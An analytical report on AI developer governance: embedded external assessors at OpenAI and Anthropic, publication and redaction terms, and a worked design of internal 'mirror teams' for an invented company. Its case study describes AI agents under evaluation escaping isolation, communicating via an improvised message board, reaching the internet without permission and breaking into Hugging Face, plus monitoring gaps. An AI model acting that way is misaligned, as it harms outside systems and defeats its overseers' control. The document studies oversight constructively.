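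An employee who sues has an advantage over most people who claim unfair dismissal. The employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can issue an injunction during the case and can order the developer to pay a successful employee's legal costs. But a lawsuit is slow, and a safety team can lose access to a model on the day its members lose their jobs.

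Contracts can silence staff as effectively as dismissals can. In May 2024, former OpenAI employees revealed that the company had made departing staff promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also restricted criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms. It then promised in its scaling policy not to use such agreements in ways that discouraged people from raising safety concerns. In both cases, criticism by current or former insiders changed the company's practice only after the criticism became public.

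### How the two companies score

The scores below run from 0 (the feature is absent) to 3 (it is fully in place). They are judgements based mainly on what the companies have published, and they cover both the staff who do the scrutiny and the directors above them.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Matching: a watcher for each executive function | 1 | 1 |
| Scrutiny rights: information, answers and a recorded objection | 2 | 2 |
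| Independent funding | 1 | 0 |
| Protection from dismissal | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI has named leads for three kinds of danger, and Anthropic has a team that tests its arguments about alignment. Neither company has described assigning someone to scrutinize each senior manager, as a shadow cabinet does for each minister. For example, the computing infrastructure team decides which projects get chips, but neither company has published a document assigning anyone to question those decisions.

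Both companies do better on scrutiny rights. OpenAI's committee can demand more evidence and hold a model until it receives that evidence. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave internal critics a more definite route to the board, and the company's later promise of regular risk reports gives outsiders more to examine. Neither company sets a deadline for managers to answer a safety employee's question about a pending decision.

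OpenAI gets one point for funding because its agreements with the two states require it to provide resources for the nonprofit's oversight. No amount has been published, and the company's earlier pledge of 20% of its computing power to a safety team suggests that publishing one may not be enough. Anthropic's scaling policy made its officer responsible for ensuring that the work had sufficient resources, but the money still comes from the ordinary company budget.

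Each company gets one point for protection from dismissal because the same California law protects staff at both. Anthropic also promised in version 2.2 to protect people who report violations of its policy, but it would judge for itself whether it had kept that promise. OpenAI's score doesn't assume that it was wrong to dismiss the three researchers. No published rule required OpenAI to get independent approval before dismissing them, and Anthropic has published no such rule either. A manager can therefore dismiss the people who gather the evidence more easily than anyone can remove the directors and trustees who rely on it.

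## Outside assessors working inside AI developers

Most of the people who gather evidence about safety at OpenAI and Anthropic work for the managers they may need to criticise. In the autumn of 2026, both companies began admitting embedded assessors, who work for outside organisations but examine a developer's models and practices from inside the company. These assessors are the closest thing an AI developer has to shadow ministers, since they owe the managers no loyalty and can't stop anything the managers do. But unlike a prime minister, who doesn't choose the shadow cabinet, a developer chooses which assessors to let in and what to show them.

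### Two pledges in September 2026

Outside organisations used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who run them, thinks this is much too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened well before development ended, so a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it. An outsider given only the model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover everyone who uses it, or what happens when a monitor raises an alarm.

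A few outsiders had already worked further inside AI developers. METR says that earlier in 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes these commitments as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much easier to keep, because a company could arguably meet it with ordinary testing before a release.

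Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started bringing in outside assessors, beginning with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

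OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Besides Apollo Research and METR, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that investigates how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that studies their internal workings.

| Assessor | Subject at OpenAI | Scale | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, including versions saved during training; some training data and test results; monitoring systems; approved staff |
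| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the monitoring of models | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Versions of the model saved during the run; records of training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, with their written reasoning; selected tests; safety case documents |
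| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | A group of researchers using Goodfire's own software | The internal workings of models |

These details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

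METR seems to have the most freedom of the four, since it can set its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access. Goodfire is the least like a shadow minister. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

### Which functions have an assessor

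OpenAI said its first assessments would focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That scope leaves several of the managers responsible for a developer's eight executive functions with no outsider to question them.

| Executive function | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Possibly Goodfire, depending on which training runs it monitors |
| Post-training | Apollo Research, METR and Transluce |
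| Evaluation | Transluce and Apollo Research |
| Internal use | Apollo Research |
| Security | None for the protection of model weights, though METR may examine the monitoring of models |
| Computing infrastructure | None |
| Product release | None |
| Policy | None |

It makes sense to begin with training and internal use, where outsiders have had the least access. Overlap between assessors in post-training may also be useful, because one group can notice what another has missed. But even the functions with several assessors don't have a shadow in the parliamentary sense. A shadow minister can ask about anything the minister does, whereas Apollo Research will test only four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control. If the head of post-training made a poor decision about something else, it would fall outside Apollo's assignment.

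OpenAI plans a wider role for outside assessors in the longer term. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports on principles that the company published in September. They were written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside experts. Assessors would examine safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and public release, and divide the work by expertise. They would also check whether OpenAI's staff had followed the conditions in a safety case. This comes close to scrutiny of a manager, because it covers what people did as well as how the model behaves.

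METR has a broader remit at Anthropic, covering the company's risks, incidents and practices, but six people can't follow every function at once. The assessment METR published in November was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a question that involves several managers.

### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI used to have more control over what outsiders could say about its models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts at the time, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing. The company said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical assessments did appear. Still, anyone who needs permission to publish has a reason to soften their criticism.

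The 2026 agreements rely more on redaction. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will see it first and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Under similar terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but can't do so just because the finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI's September principles would also give developers time to fix a problem before an assessor makes it public. Computer security researchers commonly work this way, because an early report could help attackers. But the public may then hear of a fault only after the company has launched the model.

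Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report will leave out the models outsiders know least about. The complete version will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Sending it there may well matter more than publication, because the committee can hold back a release.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether something falls into one of them. According to Sizov, the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

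METR's November assessment was a hard test of these terms. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still states its main conclusions about risk and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

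Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company accelerates its research might help competitors do the same. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

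### The rule on conversations with staff

Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a monitoring system was off for a week in October. If the agreed access includes the monitoring records, the assessor could look for the gap there and report it. Otherwise, the assessor has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI may decline, and Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but probably not that a monitor had been off.

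The rule guards against publishing a mistake, which would be unfair to OpenAI and embarrassing for the assessor. The engineer might have confused two systems, for example. A confirmed statement is also stronger evidence than a remark over lunch. But the company has less reason to confirm a remark that would harm it.

OpenAI also controls who can talk to Apollo's team, and has approved certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation gets into substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee without advance approval therefore couldn't report a manager's shortcut without the company first knowing about the conversation. After the dismissals of October 2026, many would probably keep quiet.

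Two of Transluce's terms would suit a mirror team better. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly. Managers have some reason to refuse fewer requests if they know that directors may read a list of the refusals.

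### A shadow minister's freedom to speak

Shadow ministers don't need anyone's permission to criticise. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents the courts from punishing members for what they say in parliamentary proceedings. If an official tells a shadow health secretary that a hospital programme is failing, the shadow secretary can repeat it in the Commons that afternoon, and the minister has no power to redact the claim, though he or she can deny it.

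This freedom comes with poor access to information. When British ministers share secrets with the opposition, they attach conditions much like OpenAI's. They sometimes brief opposition leaders on security matters "on Privy Council terms", which means the leaders may not repeat what they hear. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees far more, but the prime minister can require it to leave material out of its reports. The committee must then, by law, state that it has left something out.

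Embedded assessors have a slightly better version of that last right, because they can also explain how the omissions affected their work. An assessor that used the right often would make a company look secretive, which should discourage needless redactions. The right is less useful when the company has an obvious commercial reason for secrecy, as Anthropic did in November, because outsiders can't tell which redactions were necessary.

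A mirror team could be useful without publishing. If directors read its full findings before making a decision, redaction would matter much less. The public still couldn't check whether the directors had ignored the findings.

### Whether the access matches Altman's pledge

Transluce said that its access at OpenAI was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers the limited access a problem because employees help assessors find blind spots. For example, an assessor can't ask to see a system's records without knowing that the system exists.

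Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak was in dispute with OpenAI, but others with less reason for resentment also thought the company had fallen short. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. He thought the agreements plausibly satisfied the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge, and noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned only the accord.

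By early December Apollo Research was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had earlier said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent it from reaching any definite finding.

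OpenAI responded to the November criticism by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. A spokesperson said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Ahmad said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for testing important and timely safety claims.

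There are sensible reasons to start small. Every outsider with broad access could leak a secret or have their account hacked, and researchers have to spend time explaining their work. A narrow assignment is also easier to finish in six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

But these reasons would have been just as good on 12 September, when Altman made the pledge. Anthropic faces the same risks and still gave METR's team access close to that of its own staff. Anthropic then relied much more on redaction than on restricting access, so the public didn't necessarily learn more. Broad access with redacted reports is the better arrangement for scrutiny inside the company, because an assessor who has seen the evidence can still argue with the people responsible.

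### Who pays the assessors

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR is funded by donations, and it says AI companies have given it free access to models. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably withstand losing the goodwill of any one developer.

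It is less clear whether Apollo Research takes a fee for its pilot. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom declined, and said that payment never depended on the results. OpenAI will give Apollo the tools and computing power it needs for independent tests.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. The technology news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of independence, but an assessor has a reason to stay on friendly terms with a client that may one day buy it.

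Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard for people who work in the developer's offices, on its laptops and with its tools.

Even an unpaid assessor needs the developer's permission to return. An organisation that specialises in examining the most advanced models has only a few companies to examine, and a company might not invite it back after a harsh report. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, although the stated grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Short Money protects an opposition party from both pressures, because the party receives it whether or not ministers like its questions or its choice of researchers.

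### Proposals for a legal right of entry

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for regulators with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them for asking questions it dislikes. An assessor embedded at an AI developer has only a contract, and OpenAI could decline to renew Apollo's after four months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for developers of the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. The evaluators would presumably supply evidence for that decision but not make it. Amodei also suggested that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next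 one. Evaluators could examine the model during that time, while their findings could still affect how the company used it.

The outline is one executive's proposal and has no legal force. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because an established developer can afford to host evaluators more easily than a small competitor. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a lot of control to give up for an advantage over competitors.

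Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft circulating in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm others. Developers could no longer choose their assessors or set the terms of entry. The evaluators would depend on the government for their pay and protection, which would expose them to the political risks of state funding.

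As of 4 December 2026, the Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. The current Congress ends in early January, so its backers will almost certainly need to start again in the next one. Most of the Act's measures would begin 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in April 2027 and that delay applied to the evaluators, they might not enter a company until October 2028.

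## A worked design: mirror teams for an AI developer

A developer could set up mirror teams with its own staff to scrutinize its managers more closely, without waiting for Congress. The example of Larch, an invented company with made-up figures, shows how. No developer is known to have tried the design.

Larch has 1,750 staff in the eight executive functions, under six senior managers. The head of post-training also runs evaluation, and the head of product also runs policy. Each manager gets one mirror team. A committee of directors appoints the team leaders, who report to the committee and not to the chief executive.

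| Executive function | Decision to scrutinise | Records the team may see | Question the team must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Whether to start or extend a large run | Plans, data sources, forecasts of new abilities | Would anyone notice a dangerous ability before the run ends? |
| Post-training | Whether to continue a run after a warning sign | Saved versions of the model, the conduct that training rewards, reports of misbehaviour | Does the training reward conduct that Larch forbids? |
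| Evaluation | Which tests to run, for how long and with what safeguards | Test plans, all results, changes to the timetable | Did the testers have enough time and access to find a serious fault? |
| Internal use | Who may use an unreleased model, and for what | Access lists, monitoring records, incident reports | What could the model do inside Larch without anyone seeing? |
| Security | Who can reach the weights, and when to close an alert | Access logs, alerts and the reasons staff gave for closing them | Which alerts did staff close without finding the cause? |
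| Computing infrastructure | Which projects get chips | Allocation records, outage reports | Do safety tests get enough chips before a decision? |
| Product release | When to launch, to whom and with what safeguards | Test results, known faults, the launch plan | Which known faults will reach users, and who accepted them? |
| Policy | What Larch tells governments about its models | Draft statements, internal risk reports | Do the statements match the internal evidence? |

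A team can open the records in the table without asking anyone, but must request anything else. It answers its question in writing before each major decision and at least once a quarter. Like the US inspector general for the intelligence agencies, it also has to state whether it saw everything it needed.

At Larch, the manager who trains a model also decides how long to test it. A mirror team can tell the directors how often the manager shortened a test, though it can't remove the conflict of interest.

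### How many people each team gets

Like the Official Opposition's Short Money, Larch's staffing formula has a fixed part and a variable part. Each team gets two people, plus one for every 50 staff in the function it watches. Pretraining has 200 staff, for example, so its team has 2 + 4 = 6 people. The six teams have 47 people in all, about one for every 37 staff.

| Function | Staff | Team under the basic formula | Risk weight | Team under the weighted formula |
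|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 200 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Post-training and evaluation | 300 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Internal use | 100 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Security | 150 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Product release and policy | 600 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Computing infrastructure | 400 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 1,750 | 47 | | 47 |

The basic formula gives product the largest team and internal use the smallest, which is a poor match for the risks. Many of the 600 people in product probably work on billing, customer support and the like. Once a model is public, customers and outside researchers also look for its faults. An unreleased model may run with fewer safeguards, and only Larch's own staff can notice when something goes wrong.

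The directors can correct this by giving each function a risk weight from 1 to 4. Every team keeps its two basic places, which account for 12 of the 47 people. The directors then divide the other 35 in proportion to each function's score, which is its number of 50-person lots multiplied by its weight. Internal use has two lots and a weight of 4, so it scores 8, while product scores 12 with 12 lots and a weight of 1. The scores for all six functions add up to 57, so internal use gets 35 × 8 ÷ 57, or about 5 people. With its two basic places, its team grows from 4 to 7, while product's shrinks from 14 to 9.

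Setting the weights requires judgement, and a manager who dislikes scrutiny will argue for a low weight for their function. The directors should therefore set the weights once a year, with written reasons, and shouldn't lower a function's weight while an objection to its manager is unresolved.

Headcount is also only a rough guide to how much there is to watch. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's researchers launched at least tens of thousands of AI agents in parallel for one set of evaluations. With agents, a function with 100 employees could easily generate more activity than one with 600. Larch could allocate places by computing time instead, but pretraining would then get most of them because of a few very large runs.

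### One objection from start to finish

Suppose the head of internal use wants to let staff leave an unreleased model working overnight on Larch's own code, starting on Friday. On Monday the mirror team hears that the monitors may not cover every session.

1. **Request.** On Monday morning the team asks what share of overnight sessions the monitors will cover. The question goes into a register that the directors can read.
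2. **Deadline.** Managers normally have three working days to reply. Because this decision is less than a week away, the limit is 24 hours.
3. **Written reply.** On Tuesday morning the manager writes that the monitors will cover "most" sessions. The team appeals to the head of internal audit, who rules that this isn't an answer. By the evening the manager has given a figure of 70% and said that full coverage will take three more weeks.
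4. **Objection.** On Wednesday the team objects in a one-page note. It estimates a 10% chance that serious misbehaviour will go unnoticed for more than a day, and proposes that Larch allow only monitored sessions until coverage is complete. The manager refuses, because a coding project is late, and signs a statement accepting the risk.
5. **Escalation to the board.** On Thursday morning the note and the statement go to two directors on the committee, with a copy to the chief executive. Each director must confirm before Friday that they have read both. They can question the manager, ask the full board to step in or do nothing.
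6. **Publication.** After 90 days Larch publishes the objection, the reply and the outcome. It may remove security details and trade secrets but must mark each cut, and the team can say whether it considers the cuts justified.

The manager can start on Friday unless the board intervenes. But after receiving the team's note, the manager can't claim that nobody mentioned the other 30% of sessions. A manager who starts without replying has to explain that to the directors too.

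Some managers would try to avoid answering, so Larch should list the acceptable reasons for refusing a request, such as legal privilege, and treat a late reply as a refusal. It should also limit each team to five new non-urgent requests a week so that managers aren't overwhelmed.

The two part-time directors are the weakest part of the procedure, since they might confirm that they had read a note they had only skimmed. Publication gives them a reason to read carefully, because outsiders will eventually see what they knew. Larch could drop the promise to publish if an objection became embarrassing enough, so the promise should be in its governing documents, where changing it would take a board vote.

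### Would the teams have caught the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report describe several earlier warnings. The table shows where each would have appeared in Larch's records.

| Date | What happened inside OpenAI | Larch team with access to the record |
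|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Post-training and evaluation |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using such a board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. | Security |
| 4–5 July | A shared internal service failed, and OpenAI opened a security incident. | Computing infrastructure; security |
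| 7 July | OpenAI let the evaluations restart. | Post-training and evaluation |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. | None, unless someone had raised the alarm |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its own agents with the break-in. | Security |

Two groups of employees had come across the message board before July. Yet OpenAI's technical report says that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' communication. Three of Larch's teams would each have had part of the information. The internal use team, despite having the highest risk weight, might have seen nothing, because the agents were being tested and weren't working for staff. The infrastructure team would have received the outage report, but its standing question is about chips.

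The incident therefore didn't belong clearly to any one function. Similarly, OpenAI wrote in the technical report that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Responding to it can require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training.

Larch could close some of this gap with a shared list of unexplained events that every mirror team would add to and read weekly. By the end of June, the list would have contained two reports of an improvised message board, about a month apart and from different parts of the company. Larch could also create a seventh team for problems that no manager owns. Because this team would mirror no function and so have no staff to count, the basic formula would give it only two people, bringing the total to 49.

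The restart on 7 July was probably the best opportunity to use the list. A mirror team could have asked whether the people approving the restart knew about the reports from May and June. Larch's 24-hour deadline would barely have been short enough, because OpenAI opened the incident only two days before the restart. The team would also have needed somebody on duty at weekends, since the June alert came on a Saturday and the July incident was opened on a Sunday.

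Even a good question might not have prevented the break-in. The staff who advised against stopping the run in June already knew about the message board, and a mirror team might have agreed with them. OpenAI says that some of the signals should have led to an earlier response, but it is judging in hindsight. The design would more clearly have helped the July decision-makers, who didn't know something that another part of the company knew.

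Better monitoring might have helped more than any mirror team. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But somebody still has to decide which tests the software covers, and a mirror team could press a manager about the gaps, with a right to a reply. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about monitoring apparently had no such right.

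OpenAI has since begun to set clearer rules on which teams must respond to such an incident and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A mirror team would be too slow to make that decision, but it could check afterwards whether staff had followed the rule.

Outsiders can't fully check this account of who knew what. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up message boards since at least May, but METR doesn't report when those researchers found out. METR's terms didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned changes. Other developers have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during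 pre-release tests.

METR's work also suggests what a mirror team would need. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on other AI agents to read most of the material. These reviewing agents made mistakes and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. Nine people on Larch's post-training team would face the same difficulty every week and would need a large computing budget to do the job.

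### Internal audit and the three lines model

Larch could instead rely on internal audit, the third line in the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) places it outside day-to-day operations, separate from the managers who own the risks (the first line) and the specialists who support and challenge them (the second).

Companies adopted the model partly because several departments were working on risk without coordination, so they duplicated some work and missed some risks. Mirror teams don't fit the model neatly, because they challenge managers every week, as the second line does, but report to the directors, as the third line does. Under the model, Larch would need to keep the teams from becoming the managers' helpers, or they would end up assessing work they had contributed to.

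Schuett argues that internal audit could find risk controls that don't work, give the board more accurate information and receive reports from whistleblowers. Studies of other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, though this may be partly because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can spot bad practice.

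A mirror team stays with one function, whereas internal audit moves between functions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors choose their subjects by risk instead of visiting each business unit in turn. The chief audit executive proposes a plan, and the board approves it. One audit could examine whether a model is as safe as the tests suggest, another whether the company's monitoring works, and another whether warnings reach people who can act on them.

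An auditor examining how Larch contains its models could look at training, evaluation, security and infrastructure together, regardless of which manager is responsible for each. In the Hugging Face case, that might have uncovered the gap that separate mirror teams would also have had. But somebody would first have had to rate the danger highly enough to include it in the audit plan.

The main argument for mirror teams is timing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audited a subject once a year would launch about three models between audits. Auditors can work more often, even continuously, but that costs more and interrupts staff more often. A mirror team would already know the function when a decision came up, though it might have become used to the function's bad habits.

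Larch has good reason to use both mirror teams and internal auditors. The auditors could settle disputes over inadequate replies, check whether the mirror teams do their job, and each year choose a few subjects that involve several functions. They would need to stay separate from the mirror teams, since auditors who had helped write an objection couldn't fairly judge how well the procedure had worked.

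### Commitment 8 of the EU code

European rules already push developers towards some of this. Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

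These correspond closely to the three lines model. The board oversees, managers own the risks, specialists support and monitor the managers, and internal audit or a similar body provides assurance. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets developers decide who provides the assurance, as long as the results go to the board or its equivalent.

Larch's mirror teams would fit best under monitoring. They could also provide some assurance, but they would be a poor choice to judge the whole system because they are part of it. They also could not replace outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent external party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

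The code could still make the teams harder to abolish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each developer must describe in a safety framework how it allocates responsibility, and must notify the EU's AI Office of that framework. For every update, the developer must log what changed and why. If Larch named its mirror teams in the framework, it couldn't properly remove them without giving the regulator a reason.

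The code gives individual employees less help. One suggested sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. That wording doesn't cover a mirror team member who raises objections only with Larch's directors. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there has been little time to see how strictly it will interpret such a commitment.

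### Caputo's case for protected safety teams

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) focuses on the jobs and money of people who work on safety. Caputo argues that an independent board isn't enough if the chief executive controls the staff who inform it. OpenAI's leadership chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and the board relied on that group and the Preparedness team to learn about dangerous models.

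Caputo recommends that the board ratify appointments to such groups, that members have protection against removal, and that a separate fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth pay for their work. The model is the independent US agency, such as the Federal Reserve. Caputo wrote this before the Supreme Court weakened agency heads' protection from dismissal.

These protections would suit Larch's mirror teams. The directors would have to approve the dismissal of any team member, not just a leader, and a trust would pay the salaries. Caputo's plan doesn't assign a watcher to each manager, so the two proposals solve different problems and Larch could adopt both.

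Protecting individuals still leaves a company free to reorganise their team. A rule against unfair dismissal, for example, wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's reorganisation of its preparedness work. Larch would also need a rule that the directors must approve any decision to merge or divide a mirror team or move its members elsewhere.

Caputo accepts that protected teams would cause friction and use money that could have gone into useful products. Larch would also find it harder to remove someone who was bad at the job. Fixed three-year terms would limit that problem without a dispute over each person's performance.

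### Objections to the design

Larch's managers would probably complain first that they already answer to enough people. The head of post-training might get similar questions from a mirror team, internal audit, an embedded assessor and a regulator. If all six mirror teams sent their full five requests every week, and each request took two hours to answer, staff would spend 60 hours a week on them. That is little for a company of 1,750 people, but much of the work would fall on a few senior researchers. A common register would let staff reuse earlier answers, and internal audit could start from the mirror teams' files. Mirror teams should also avoid repeating a test unless they have reason to doubt the result.

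Leaks are a more serious risk. Larch would give 47 people regular access to its plans, faults and security alerts. Gomez and colleagues suggest precautions including different levels of access, secure rooms for the most sensitive material and access that expires. Each of Larch's teams could see detailed records only for its own function, while the shared list of unexplained events would describe each event in a sentence or two. That might be too little to reveal a connection between events, so the seventh team would need to be able to ask for details.

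Secrecy rules can also be used against people who follow them. To avoid a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, Larch should automatically record who opens each document and let the directors review those records before anyone on a mirror team loses access. This would protect the company from careless employees and protect employees from false accusations.

Mirror teams may also come to share the outlook of the people they watch, because they would eat lunch with them, learn their reasons for every shortcut and perhaps hope to work for them later. Even outsiders feel some of this pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI and spent only six days there. It stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction.

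Moving people between teams would help, but yearly moves could leave them little time to build up institutional memory, which was Caputo's criticism of the yearly rotation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. With three-year terms, Larch could replace about a third of each team every year. It could also ask one mirror team to check a sample of another's closed cases for objections that the other team should have made. Larch would have to keep former members from moving straight into jobs under the managers they had watched, which would make recruitment harder.

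The shortage of qualified people is the hardest objection to answer. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and described the market for top technical talent willing to work in government as extremely tight. Larch alone would need nearly half that number. It could pay more than a government, but it would compete with its own research teams for staff, and every good alignment researcher who joined a mirror team would have less time to make models safer.

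Not every place needs such a researcher. Gomez and colleagues point out that audits of models require scarce AI specialists, but people with ordinary security and computing experience can do much of the work on access controls and monitoring. The weighted formula gives 23 places to pretraining, post-training and internal use, and most of these would need AI expertise. Experienced auditors, security engineers and product staff could fill many of the other 24.

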